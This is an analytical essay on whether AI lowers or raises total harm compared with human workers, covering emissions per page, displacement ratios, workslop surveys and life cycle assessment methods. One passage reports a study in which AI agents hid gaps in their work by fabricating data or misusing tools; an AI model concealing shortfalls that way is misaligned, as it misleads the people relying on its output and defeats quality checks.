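# Does AI replace human harm or add to it? Comparing AI with the human alternative in emissions, errors, persuasion and work

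## The argument that AI does less harm than the human it replaces

People often judge how much harm an AI system does by comparing it with the person who would otherwise do the work. They usually take one task at a time and estimate the harm the AI and the human would each do in completing it. If the estimate for the AI is lower, it seems to follow that giving it the work will reduce harm.

The reasoning appears in at least four debates. On emissions, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, estimated that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas per page of text than human writers. On safety, supporters of self-driving cars point to fewer crashes per mile. On propaganda, some people are reassured if an AI-written message persuades readers no better than a human-written one. In economics, people observe that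 AI needs less labour per unit of output. They usually draw the gloomy conclusion that jobs will disappear, but they too reason from the single unit to the total.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the argument in February 2026, when an interviewer at a summit in India asked him about the electricity that AI uses. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, and he included twenty years of food in that energy. He then said the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model needs to answer a question and the energy a person needs, and that AI had probably already caught up on that measure. The first comparison counts far more human energy than the second, so the result depends on what is included.

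Five terms are useful for analyzing the argument. A *functional unit* is the unit of service used to compare the two sides, such as one page written or one mile driven. The term comes from life cycle assessment, the method engineers use to add up a product's environmental burdens. A *per-task comparison* compares the harm an AI and a human each do per functional unit, such as the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per page written. The *human baseline* is the human figure in that comparison, such as the crash rate of ordinary drivers on the same roads. *Substitution* happens when an AI does a task in place of a human, as when a publisher sends a manual to a translation model and cancels the freelancer's contract. *Addition* happens when an AI does a task that no human would have done, as when a shop generates product descriptions in forty languages that it would never have paid anyone to translate.

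With those terms, the argument needs five premises.

1. The AI and the human do the same job to the same standard.
2. Each AI task displaces a human task, so the total amount of activity stays the same. "How many human tasks each AI task displaces" deals with this directly. The sections on rebound, on total energy use, on the number of errors and on jobs follow what happens when activity grows.
3. The human's harm stops when the human stops. A writer who loses a commission still heats a flat and eats dinner. See "Which human emissions stop when AI does the work".
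4. Total harm is the sum of independent single harms. A thousand drivers make a thousand different mistakes, while a thousand cars with the same software may all make the same one. See "Errors with a common cause" and "Persuasion per message and persuasion in total".
5. The human chosen for comparison is the real alternative. A diagnostic model may beat the average doctor in a trial and then take over from a specialist, or from nobody. See "Which human is the right comparison" and, for cases where the alternative itself keeps changing, "Misuse: marginal risk and a moving baseline".

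If all five hold, a lower harm per unit means a lower total. Suppose an office needs 100 pages a month, and each page does 10 units of harm if a human writes it and 1 if an AI does. If AI writes all the pages, the monthly total falls from 1,000 to 100. If the office keeps its writers as busy as before and adds 100 AI pages, the total rises to 1,100, even though the harm per page is the same. A large advantage still matters, because an office that had switched completely could order ten times as many pages before the harm returned to its old level.

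AI can emit less per page than a human and still raise total emissions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a model of the climate and the economy in which AI raises total emissions unless climate policy becomes stricter. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue more generally that better technical efficiency does not by itself guarantee less environmental harm. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out rebound effects, the growth in use that efficiency can bring.

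### Equal length and equal use

The functional unit, a page, measures only length. A reader wants instructions to follow or enough information to make a decision, and two 250-word pages can differ completely in how well they provide that. Premise 1 is easy to overlook because the AI and the human both produced a page, so both seem to have done the job.

Tomlinson and colleagues base their conclusion on the assumption that the AI's writing is good enough "for whatever task may be at hand". They also leave revision out of the calculation because human and AI drafts both need it. That is reasonable if both need about the same amount, but they leave that question for future work.

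Their own figures show how much hangs on the answer. They charge a US resident about 1.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (all greenhouse gases, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect) for every hour of life. At that rate a page written by hand costs around 1,400 grams, against a gram or two for the AI's page. They remark in passing that the minute a person spends typing the prompt and waiting costs 30 grams on the same scale, some fifteen times the AI's share. Counting that minute reduces ChatGPT's advantage over an American writer from about 1,100 times to about 44. If the AI page then needs ten more minutes of checking than the human page would have, the advantage falls to a little over four times, and at around 48 extra minutes it is gone. (Whether anyone should charge a person's whole life to their writing in the first place is a matter for premise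 3.)

The AI's own electricity hardly affects this result, since nine useless drafts for every good one would add perhaps 20 grams of emissions. The time people spend on drafts that only look finished is what uses up the advantage.

Checking and fixing AI-generated work often takes up somebody else's time. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that 187 respondents, 18.9% of the total, described AI as passing work to the next person more than removing it. Recipients had to verify claims the sender had not checked, sort through unnecessary material, or redo the task. One respondent complained about colleagues who send AI text with a note asking the reader to verify it: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" A comparison that counted only the sender's time would record a saving in each of these cases.

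How often premise 1 fails depends a good deal on the kind of task. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, reports that in randomised trials generative AI can improve the speed and quality of work on both simple and complex tasks. The gains are most consistent on structured tasks, while results on ambiguous tasks vary with the user's skill and strategy. So for well-specified work, the premise may even underrate the AI, whose page could be better than the human's. However, the trials were short and artificial, and they involved no colleagues, so nobody received the result and found out whether it was useful.

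*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) is less favourable to AI. It compared AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step computer tasks on their own, with human workers on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents' work was worse, and they often concealed the gaps by fabricating data or misusing advanced tools. Agents have improved enormously since then, so the size of the quality gap is out of date. The concealment matters more for per-task comparisons, because a quick quality check will miss faults that look like valid results.

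*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) lists superficial competence as a typical mark of "AI slop", or low-grade AI content: it displays skill that would take real expertise without AI, but has little substance. Good grammar and a tidy layout are now much weaker evidence than they used to be that somebody thought about the contents, so a functional unit that anyone can check at a glance, such as a page count, will tend to make the AI look better than it is. A unit closer to the purpose of the work, such as one memo that the reader can act on without further work, is harder to measure, but it includes the reader's time in the totals for both the AI and the human writer.

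AI may not do less harm than a human even per unit of work. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that language models are likely to emit about ten times as much carbon dioxide as manual work on comparable software development tasks.

### Judging AI with no baseline

Despite these difficulties, counting only the harm that AI does would be the opposite mistake, because that count cannot show whether AI or the human alternative is worse. A city deciding whether to license driverless taxis learns very little from the fact that they crashed forty times last year. It also needs to know how often human drivers crash over the same distance on the same streets.

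The debate over "workslop" is a good example. Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, introduced the word in the *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025 for AI-generated work that looks polished but does not move the task forward. In their survey of 1,150 American desk workers, 40% said they had received such work in the past month, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). The researchers used the time respondents said they spent on it to estimate a cost of $186 a month per worker, or more than $9 million a year for a large organisation. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* reports that workers estimated 15.4% of everything they receive is workslop.

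Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, examined the survey's questions. They covered work that people believed was AI-generated and that looked complete but was unhelpful, low in quality or careless. None covered bad work that colleagues had written themselves, which Collins says he has spent plenty of time fixing. He also points out that none covered helpful AI work or time saved by AI. Without that information, he argues, the survey has not measured lost productivity at all.

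Bad memos existed before ChatGPT. For *The State of Business Writing*, Bernoff (2016) surveyed 547 people who wrote for work at least two hours a week, not counting email. Of these, 81% agreed that poorly written material wasted a lot of their time, and 65% said that what they read was often too long. They rated the effectiveness of what they read at 5.4 out of 10 and of what they wrote at 6.9. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because their questions differ and Bernoff recruited many of his respondents through his blog and a webinar on clear writing. He warns that they care more about writing than most professionals do. Still, his figures make it very hard to believe that bad writing wasted no time before AI, as the $9 million estimate assumes.

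BetterUp's own page contains a partial baseline. By the workers' own estimates, dealing with one piece of workslop took 1 hour and 51 minutes on average, roughly 20 minutes more than the task would have taken if the sender had simply done it. On that estimate, about 91 of the 111 minutes would have gone into the task anyway. If only the extra 20 minutes count as a loss, the estimated cost falls from $186 to about $34 a month, and from $9 million to about $1.6 million a year. These are still rough guesses by people recalling work that had annoyed them, but they do compare workslop with the human alternative.

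Some of the bad work that survey respondents attribute to AI may be human work. *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026), a paper on the ethics of the practice, points out that recipients may be unable to tell workslop from ordinary low-quality work, since the definition depends on both the quality of the output and whether AI produced it. Respondents could also make the opposite mistake and take hollow AI text for a colleague's own.

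Collins suggests that people who use AI to produce slop would probably have produced slop anyway, but he has no more data for this than the survey had against it. De Fine Licht cites a later survey in which recipients traced their workslop to an average of 2.2 colleagues, roughly one in five of the people they worked with closely. This result is equally consistent with a few colleagues who were already careless and a few heavy AI users whose earlier work was fine. *Workslop*, a survey of 962 American desk workers, found that people sent more workslop where their organisations encouraged AI use and where they had little control over how they used it. This suggests that workplace pressure produces some workslop that would not otherwise exist, though an association cannot prove it.

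Bad work also takes less effort to produce than it used to. Padding out a thin report used to take an employee an afternoon, which limited how many such reports reached everyone else. According to Kommers et al., one mark of slop is that it takes little or none of the effort that the same output would take without AI. So even if the average AI memo is no worse than the average bad human memo, there may be many more AI memos.

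A better survey would ask about all poor work, whether by people or AI, and about the hours AI saved as well as the hours it wasted. It would question workers before and after a firm adopted AI tools, or compare teams with and without them. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that the workslop researchers advise managers to hold AI work and human work to the same standards, though their own questionnaire did not.

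De Fine Licht's moral judgment of workslop includes a similar comparison. He argues that producing it is wrong when it imposes burdens that are substantial, avoidable and "nonredundant", meaning roughly that the reader would not have had to bear them anyway. A worthless AI memo adds no burden if it replaces an equally worthless human one, but it does if the reader gets both.

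## How many human tasks each AI task displaces

The second premise is that every AI task replaces a human one. The *displacement ratio*, d, measures how far this holds. It is the number of human tasks that disappear for each task the AI does. If a publisher orders 100 AI translations and commissions 60 fewer from freelancers than it otherwise would have, d is 0.6. A d of 1 means full substitution, and a d of 0 means pure addition.

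An AI task adds its own harm, h_AI, to the total, and it removes d human tasks. Each of those human tasks carried a harm of h_human, of which only the avoidable share, a, really stops when the human no longer does the work ("Which human emissions stop when AI does the work" deals with a). The change in total harm per AI task is therefore:

h_AI − d × a × h_human

A negative result means that total harm falls. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even ratio, d*, at which AI neither raises nor lowers the total:

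d* = h_AI / (a × h_human)

Suppose an AI task does 1 unit of harm, a human task does 10, and all of the human's harm is avoidable (a = 1). If ten AI tasks displace three human ones (d = 0.3), each AI task adds 1 unit of harm and avoids 3, so total harm falls by 2. If a hundred AI tasks displace only five human ones (d = 0.05), each adds 1 unit and avoids 0.5, so total harm rises by 0.5, even though the AI does a tenth of the harm per task. Break-even is at d = 0.1, so nine out of ten AI tasks could be work that nobody would otherwise have done without total harm rising.

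If the AI's harm is 8 instead of 1, it still does less harm per task than the human, but the break-even ratio rises to 0.8, and at d = 0.3 each AI task adds 5 units of harm. The smaller the AI's per-task advantage, the more human tasks each AI task must displace to avoid adding harm. The table gives the break-even ratio for several sizes of advantage, first if all the human's harm is avoidable and then if only a fifth of it is.

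| Human harm per task, as a multiple of AI harm | Break-even d if a = 1 | Break-even d if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 44 | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| 1,100 | 0.0009 | 0.0045 |

The last two multiples are ChatGPT's advantage over an American writer, first without and then with the minute spent on the prompt. Even at 44, only one human page has to disappear for every 44 AI pages to break even, which is easy to believe. If checking brings the advantage down to four, one has to disappear for every four, and whether that happens depends on who is using the AI and for what. Where the break-even ratio is above 1, each AI task would have to remove more than one human task.

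### Sharing out harm and changing it

Life cycle assessment, the method the functional unit comes from, has two forms whose results people often confuse. In an *attributional* assessment, the analyst works out what share of existing burdens belongs to a product. In a *consequential* assessment, the analyst estimates how a particular decision would change the total burden.

Attributional and consequential assessments can give very different results for the same activity. If a data centre contracts for all the power from an old hydroelectric dam that was already running at full output, an attributional assessment would give it a tiny carbon footprint, since the dam emits almost nothing. But the dam's former customers now buy electricity from a gas plant, which burns more gas to serve them. A consequential assessment would count the emissions from that extra gas toward the data centre's footprint.

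Tomlinson and colleagues' figure for human emissions, the writer's hourly share of an American's emissions, is attributional. That is a reasonable way to divide up a total, but it leaves out the displacement ratio, so the result would be the same whether AI had replaced every writer or none. Only a consequential assessment, which estimates the change in emissions, can address whether using AI reduces them.

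Consequential assessment is much harder because it needs a *reference scenario*, an account of what would have happened without the product. *Decision-Making under Environmental Complexity*, by Ekchajzer, Letondal and colleagues, reviews nine methods for estimating the net impact of digital services. All nine compare a world with the service to a reference scenario, which nobody can observe.

Their main example is Vinted, a platform for selling second-hand clothes. A consultancy working for Vinted surveyed 350,000 users and concluded that the platform had avoided 453,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2021, reasoning mostly that a second-hand purchase saves the production of a new garment. It based the displacement ratio on what customers said they would have done if they had not found the item on Vinted. Ekchajzer and colleagues object that people like to give the answer that reflects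 well on them, in this case that they would have bought new. The consultancy did allow for impulse purchases on Vinted, but not for the extra clothes people may buy elsewhere with the money they saved or earned there.

Estimates for AI have the same weakness. Cook, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Counting Carbon*, reworked a published case study of AI's net carbon impact to follow principles common to most assessment frameworks, and the result changed greatly.

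### Clean energy and recycled aluminium

Other fields have been trying to measure displacement for longer, and they have often found it to be well below one.

York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, examined the assumption, which he found in many energy forecasts, that each unit of non-fossil energy replaces a unit from coal, oil or gas. Using World Bank data on up to 132 nations from 1960 to 2009, he modelled how fossil energy use per person varied with non-fossil energy use per person. The models controlled for national income, fixed differences between countries and events that affected every country in the same year, and some also controlled for urbanisation, manufacturing and the age of the population. One-for-one displacement would have produced a ratio of about 1.

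York estimated that each unit of non-fossil energy displaced 0.13 to 0.22 units of fossil energy. For electricity the figure was 0.08 to 0.09, so a country needed to generate more than 11 kilowatt-hours of non-fossil power to displace one kilowatt-hour of fossil power. The ratio did not differ significantly between decades or between richer and poorer countries. Nuclear power displaced the most (0.16 to 0.22), and hydropower displaced about 0.09 to 0.10. Wind, solar and other newer renewables showed no significant displacement, but they were then such a small part of the mix that York thought their potential hard to judge.

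These are associations in national records, and they may understate displacement. If a country's demand grows for reasons the models miss, it will build more power stations of every kind, and the clean ones will seem to have replaced nothing. Sikirica (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, re-estimated the ratio for electricity using data from 146 nations up to 2021 and a model that let it vary by country. Her average was 0.79, many times York's figure. Among the wealthier, trade-dominant "core" nations it was 0.38, not statistically distinguishable from zero, while nations in the middle of the world trading system displaced fossil power at about one for one or better. The ratio evidently depends on place, period and method, so it would be a mistake to apply any single energy figure to AI.

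Clean power still reduced emissions when the ratio was low, but by less. If a power source emits 2% as much carbon as the fossil plant it competes with, its break-even ratio is 0.02, and even York's lowest estimate is above that. York concluded that taxing or otherwise suppressing fossil fuels directly would probably work better than simply building alternatives. The BBC's *Fossil fuels* notes that new renewable capacity in poor rural areas may replace nothing and still contribute to development.

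Recycling is closer to the AI argument because its advocates also reason from the harm per unit. A tonne of recycled aluminium does less environmental damage than a tonne made from ore, so people conclude that recycling more of it must help. In *Toward Estimating Displaced Primary Production from Recycling*, Zink, Geyer and Startz calculate the net impact of recycling as the impact of the recycled material minus the impact of each material it displaces multiplied by that material's displacement rate, which is the same form as the expression above. They found that life cycle assessments usually assumed a rate of one, often without mentioning it.

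To estimate the real rate in the United States, they built a model of supply and demand for both kinds of aluminium from data for 1971 to 2013, then simulated a lasting 5% increase in the supply of recycled metal. In their main version, the median displacement was 12% at first and fell to 7% after fifteen years. They call the results preliminary, and in the first period the middle 90% of estimates spanned 120 percentage points and extended below zero. But the probability of full displacement was under 5% in that version.

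They also explain where the rest of the metal goes. Extra recycled supply can lower the price of aluminium and so enlarge the whole market (see "Rebound and the Jevons paradox"), or the recycled metal can displace another material, such as steel, copper or plastic. AI could do the same. An AI-generated illustration may replace a stock photograph, in which case h_human should be the harm of finding a stock photograph, not painting a picture.

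The ratio can also be negative. When Zink and colleagues simulated a rise in demand for recycled aluminium instead of a rise in supply, 87% of their estimates were below zero, meaning that production from ore also rose. An AI system has a negative ratio if its work creates more human tasks than it removes, for example if a firm has to hire more recruiters to handle a surge in AI-written job applications.

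Companies may look for products that displace little. *Circular Economy Rebound*, from the International Society for Industrial Ecology, describes Zink and Geyer's research on reuse and recycling. That research notes that the consultancy McKinsey advises clients to choose "circular" investments that will not reduce their existing sales. This makes sense for the seller, but it means the new products add to the old ones instead of replacing them. A software company has the same reason to prefer AI products that customers buy in addition to the human work they already pay for.

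### What people would have done without AI

The best-known estimate for AI comes from Anthropic (2025). The company, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included nice-to-have interactive dashboards, tedious documentation and testing, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Similarly, in usage records for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 8.6% of tasks were fixes for small annoyances that people said they would usually have put off.

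If 27% of the tasks had no human counterpart, d can be at most 0.73. For an AI that does a tenth of the human's harm, break-even is 0.1, far below 0.73, and the extra tasks hardly matter. For an AI that does 20% less harm than the human, break-even is 0.8, so the extra tasks are enough to make total harm rise instead of fall.

The true ratio could be a good deal lower than 0.73, because Claude did not do the other 73% of the work alone. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They usually stayed involved and checked the output, so their time still belongs on the AI side of the comparison. Anthropic also could not tell how people used the hours they saved. If an engineer spends a saved hour on another task, that task replaces the one that was displaced.

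Anthropic's own output figures also suggest a ratio below 0.73. When its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests (batches of code changes that engineers submit and colleagues accept) rose by 67% per engineer per day, or 167 for every 100 before. Assuming the tool caused the whole increase and the batches stayed about the same size, those 167 displaced at most 100 unaided ones, a ratio of 0.6, even if Claude contributed to all of them. The ratio is lower if engineers still wrote some without Claude. The assumptions about cause and batch size are shaky, but the estimate starts from a count of finished work rather than an opinion about what engineers would have done without AI.

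METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains why output grows in this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests. The eight AI-assisted pull requests displace four unaided ones, so d for pull requests is 0.5, and the engineer still works eight hours. The new day's output would have taken twelve hours by hand, but AI did not save four hours, because the engineer would never have written eight pull requests by hand.

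METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that somebody does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would have taken by hand. The research group Epoch AI likewise treats its own estimates of the time that AI saves engineers as an upper bound, since without AI the engineers "would build less, or build differently".

Evidence from 2026 suggests that people often use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have done. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR put the question. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. METR did not ask how many of the tasks were new, so the survey does not give a displacement ratio.

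Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that, among Claude users who mentioned an effect on their productivity, 48% described a wider scope of work and 40% greater speed. Anthropic used Claude to classify open-ended answers from people with personal accounts who chose to take part, and did not ask about these effects directly.

When AI lets one person do more kinds of work, it may still displace a human task. One respondent described himself as "a non tech guy" who was now a full-stack developer, able to build every part of an application. If he would otherwise have paid a programmer, his new ability displaced the programmer's task rather than one of his own. Another said that hiring a social media manager would be over budget, so the AI probably displaced nobody. (The section "Which human is the right comparison" also discusses people who have no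 professional to turn to.) Anthropic's 2025 *Claude at Work Survey* is better on this point because it defines added work as work where "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't".

People's answers to such questions are weak evidence, even when the questions are worded well. In an earlier METR study, developers who had just finished their tasks overestimated AI's effect on task time by an average of 40 percentage points. Estimating what would have happened to a task without AI is harder still. In METR's 2026 survey, two questions about value that should have produced matching answers produced noticeably different ones. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the lowest gains of any group.

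The 27% figure also has its own weaknesses. Respondents chose from five bands, the lowest being 0 to 20%, so someone who used AI only for work they would have done anyway gave the same answer as someone for whom nearly a fifth of the AI work was new. The form began by asking for the respondent's name, and the employer running the survey makes Claude. It is harder to guess how this would bias the answers than in the Vinted survey, where the flattering answer was obvious, because staff who wanted to praise Claude could say either that it made new work possible or that it took over old work.

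Respondents may also not know what would have happened without AI. An engineer can say whether she would have built a dashboard herself, but not whether her manager would have hired a contractor to build it next spring. The evidence also comes from a single software company full of early adopters, where there is always another feature to add. Other work is more limited. The number of tax returns in a country depends on the number of taxpayers, so an AI that fills one in will nearly always displace a person's effort. Product descriptions are more like dashboards, because a company can keep adding them, and an AI that writes one may not displace anyone's work.

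Zink and colleagues advise recyclers to report the break-even ratio along with the per-unit figures, and that advice makes sense for AI too. Readers then only need to judge whether displacement is above or below that ratio. A survey that is wrong by 30 points is probably still good enough if the ratio is 0.02, but it is useless if the ratio is 0.7.

Better measurements would compare the amount of work people do with and without AI. A firm could give the tools to some teams months before others and count all the tasks each group did, with or without AI. Randomising single tasks is becoming difficult. In trials by METR (2026), software developers chose which tasks to submit, knowing they might have to do them without AI. By February, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. Some of those may be tasks they would never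 have done without it.

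## Which human emissions stop when AI does the work

The third premise is that the human's harm stops when the human stops doing the task. The avoidable share, a, in the break-even formula is the fraction of that harm that stops. If an analyst attributes 100 grams of carbon dioxide to a task, and 70 of those grams would be emitted anyway, a is 0.3.

Some human harms almost entirely stop when AI does the work. For example, a driver who stays at home can't crash, so nearly all of the driver's crash risk is avoidable. It is much harder to show this for carbon emissions, because the best-known comparisons count a writer's emissions from heating, driving and eating, most of which continue no matter who writes the page.

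### Counting the carbon in a page

Tomlinson and colleagues get their 1.7 kilograms an hour by dividing a US resident's yearly footprint, about 15 tonnes, by all the hours in a year. They also assume a writing speed of 300 words an hour, which a writers' magazine attributed to Mark Twain, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes and accounts for 1,400 grams. The same method gives about 180 grams per page for a resident of India, whose yearly footprint is 1.9 tonnes.

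Their figure for ChatGPT is 2.2 grams per query. Running the model accounts for 0.38 grams, which they took from an informal online estimate. The other 1.84 grams are each query's share of the emissions from training. They assumed that OpenAI retrained the model once a month and divided the 552 tonnes from training GPT-3 among 300 million queries. Most of the estimate therefore depends on a guess about how often a company retrains its model and how many people use it.

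(Dividing 1,400 by 2.2 gives a ratio of about 640, while their published ratio for ChatGPT is 1,100, which would need about 1.3 grams per page. The calculations below use 2.2 grams, the figure less favourable to AI.)

They also estimated the emissions from the writer's computer alone. In those 50 minutes, a laptop drawing 75 watts produces 27 grams and a desktop drawing 200 watts produces 72. They inferred from typical prices that a commercial picture takes an illustrator 3.2 hours. Over that time, emissions are 5,500 grams for an American illustrator and 100 grams for the laptop alone.

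Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise more cautiously in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. They estimated that servers running their main model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3-70B, use 0.017 kilowatt-hours to write a 500-word page, or just under 0.02 with cooling and other overheads. Generating that electricity on the average US grid emits 7.6 grams, which they doubled to about 15 grams to allow for manufacturing the hardware. They did not add a separate share for training or count the writer's education.

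The human estimate includes only emissions from generating electricity, 4.2 tonnes a year for each American. At that rate, the 100 minutes spent writing the page produce about 800 grams, 53 times as much as the AI. Counting an American's entire footprint raises the figure to 2,700 grams, about 177 times as much as the AI. The energy comparison is even more sensitive to this choice. The human uses 44 times as much energy as the AI if only household electricity counts, and about 860 times as much if all energy does.

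The ratios for an Indian resident are much smaller, at 13 for carbon and 3.4 for energy. Ren and colleagues warn that larger models could use more energy than human labour, especially in India. With Gemma-2B-it, a far smaller model that they ran themselves, the carbon ratio was 4,400 for an American and 1,100 for an Indian.

### What an AI task uses now

Both papers describe models from 2024 or earlier, and people now use AI for much longer tasks than writing a page. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published energy estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them all to include servers and data centre overheads but exclude training and hardware manufacture.

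The table gives his central values and three conversions. The carbon column uses the US average of 0.384 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The laptop column shows how long a 75-watt laptop would take to use the same electricity, and the last column shows how long an average American takes to emit the same amount of carbon at 1.7 kilograms an hour.

| AI task | Electricity | Carbon dioxide equivalent | Laptop time | American's time |
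|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.13 g | 16 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.8 g | 4 minutes | 4 seconds |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 58 g | 2 hours | 2 minutes |
| One coding-agent session | 321 Wh | 123 g | 4.3 hours | 4 minutes |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 830 g | 29 hours | 29 minutes |

A short chat answer is about as long as Tomlinson and colleagues' page, and its energy use is the most reliable figure here. Five independent estimates for the main consumer chat systems agree within a factor of 1.8. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. The reasoning figure ranges from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours and is much less reliable, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study. Analysts estimated the agent figures from counts of tokens, the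 word fragments that a model reads and writes. Their estimates for a session range from 41 to 1,200 watt-hours.

Agents use so much more because they read far more than they write. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, covering 42 sessions and 752 tasks. Of nearly a billion tokens, 94.8% were text that the model had already processed and was reading again from a cache, which saves it from processing the text from scratch. The model still has to consult the cached text for every new token, and the computation this takes grows with the length of the conversation.

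The usual estimation tool, EcoLogits, bases its estimate of chip energy on output tokens alone. It puts the whole ten weeks at about 10 kilowatt-hours. Vartziotis and colleagues added the energy used for rereading and got about 250. Per task, the two estimates are 13 and 330 watt-hours, on either side of Bahi's 150. Nobody has checked either method against metered electricity for such long conversations, so the factor of 25 is only the difference between two modeled estimates. If the engineer had started every task in a fresh conversation, the higher estimate would have been about 60% lower.

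Outside estimates can also be too high. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies, cites evidence that benchmarks overstate the energy used to run models by 4 to 20 times because they miss the energy saved by serving many users at once. In its worked example, a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model causes between 3.2 and 13.4 tonnes of emissions, depending on the calculation method. Training contributes 32% to 56% of the footprint, but the true share depends on the total number of tokens a model will process, which no leading developer discloses.

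The total training emissions to divide among queries are also uncertain. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* reports that the final training run caused 37% of the project's emissions for the language model BLOOM, 50% for OLMo and only 4% for the speech model Moshi. Experiments, failed runs and testing caused the rest. Tomlinson and colleagues' figure of 552 tonnes is for GPT-3's training. If that was 37% of the project's emissions, ChatGPT's emissions per query rise from 2.2 grams to 5.4. If it was 4%, they rise to 46 grams, which is more than the writer's laptop emits but only about a thirtieth of the writer's assigned footprint.

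### Renting part of a person's life

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem strange to attribute a share of a person's overall emissions to a page of writing, but they argue that an employer is "effectively renting a portion of that person's life", typically 40 hours a week. A salary has to support the whole person, not just replace the calories burned in typing. They think environmental accounts should likewise include everything the worker emits during those hours, including the commute. They say a narrower count lets companies shift the burden of their workforce onto everyone else.

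The obvious objection is that a person who doesn't get the commission still goes on living and emitting. People raised it early. VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans* covers criticism of the human comparison from Sasha Luccioni, who researches AI's environmental impact, and the authors' reply about where to draw the boundaries.

By Tomlinson and colleagues' method, a publisher that moves a page from an American writer to an Indian one cuts emissions by about 1,220 grams. But the move only changes who gets paid. The American still drives the same car and the Indian still lives in the same house. The gap between the two countries' ratios comes from how Americans and Indians live and has almost nothing to do with writing.

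The defence is reasonable as a rule for assigning responsibility, since somebody has to answer for a worker's commute and the employer is a good candidate. But Tomlinson and colleagues state that using AI "is likely to be less environmentally impactful than writing equivalent text oneself". That is a claim about the effects of a choice, and the defence can't support it because it is an attributional argument.

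If the emissions from a writer's daily life count toward her page, those of the engineers who build and run the AI should count toward the AI's pages. Tomlinson and colleagues left the engineers out, and compared this to leaving out the writer's parents. The analogy is weak, because an AI company pays its engineers to produce the service, while nobody pays the writer's parents for the page. Including the engineers would not change much, however. A thousand American staff working full time would account for about 3,500 tonnes a year, or roughly 1 gram per query at 10 million queries a day. ChatGPT's footprint would rise from 2.2 grams per query to a little over 3.

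Sometimes a person's whole way of life depends on the job. For example, a company might use AI instead of moving an employee from India to the United States, where the average footprint is 13 tonnes a year higher. That may avoid a large part of the extra emissions. Most decisions to use AI for a page or a report have no such effect.

A writer who loses her income may also spend less and so emit less, but it is odd to count her being poorer as an environmental benefit. The employer still has the money. Ren and colleagues put the cost of their page at $12.08 for an American on the minimum wage and $0.08 for an AI. If the employer spent the $12 it saved on more AI, that would emit between 380 and 1,600 grams at the rates in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, compared with the 800 grams supposedly emitted for the human page. The employer is unlikely to spend the whole saving on AI, but it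 will spend it on something ("Rebound and the Jevons paradox" discusses such spending).

### How much has to stop

The table gives the break-even displacement ratio for both papers' main comparisons with an American writer, under different assumptions about which of the writer's emissions stop. For Llama-3-70B, the table uses Ren and colleagues' 800 grams as the writer's whole footprint. They excluded the writer's computer to avoid counting it twice, so the computer figures come from Tomlinson and colleagues, doubled for the longer page.

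| What stops when the writer stops | Break-even d, ChatGPT | Break-even d, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything charged to the writer | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Only a desktop computer | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Only a laptop | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Nothing | none | none |

If all of the human writer's emissions stop, ChatGPT breaks even by replacing one human page for every 640 it produces, and it is hard to imagine a use of AI that would fall short of that. If only the laptop's emissions stop, about 2% of the human emissions are avoidable, and ChatGPT has to replace one human page for every 12 it produces. That is still a comfortable margin for ordinary office writing, but Llama-3-70B has to replace about one for every four, which leaves much less room. If none of the human emissions stop, each AI page adds a few grams to the total, however many human pages it replaces.

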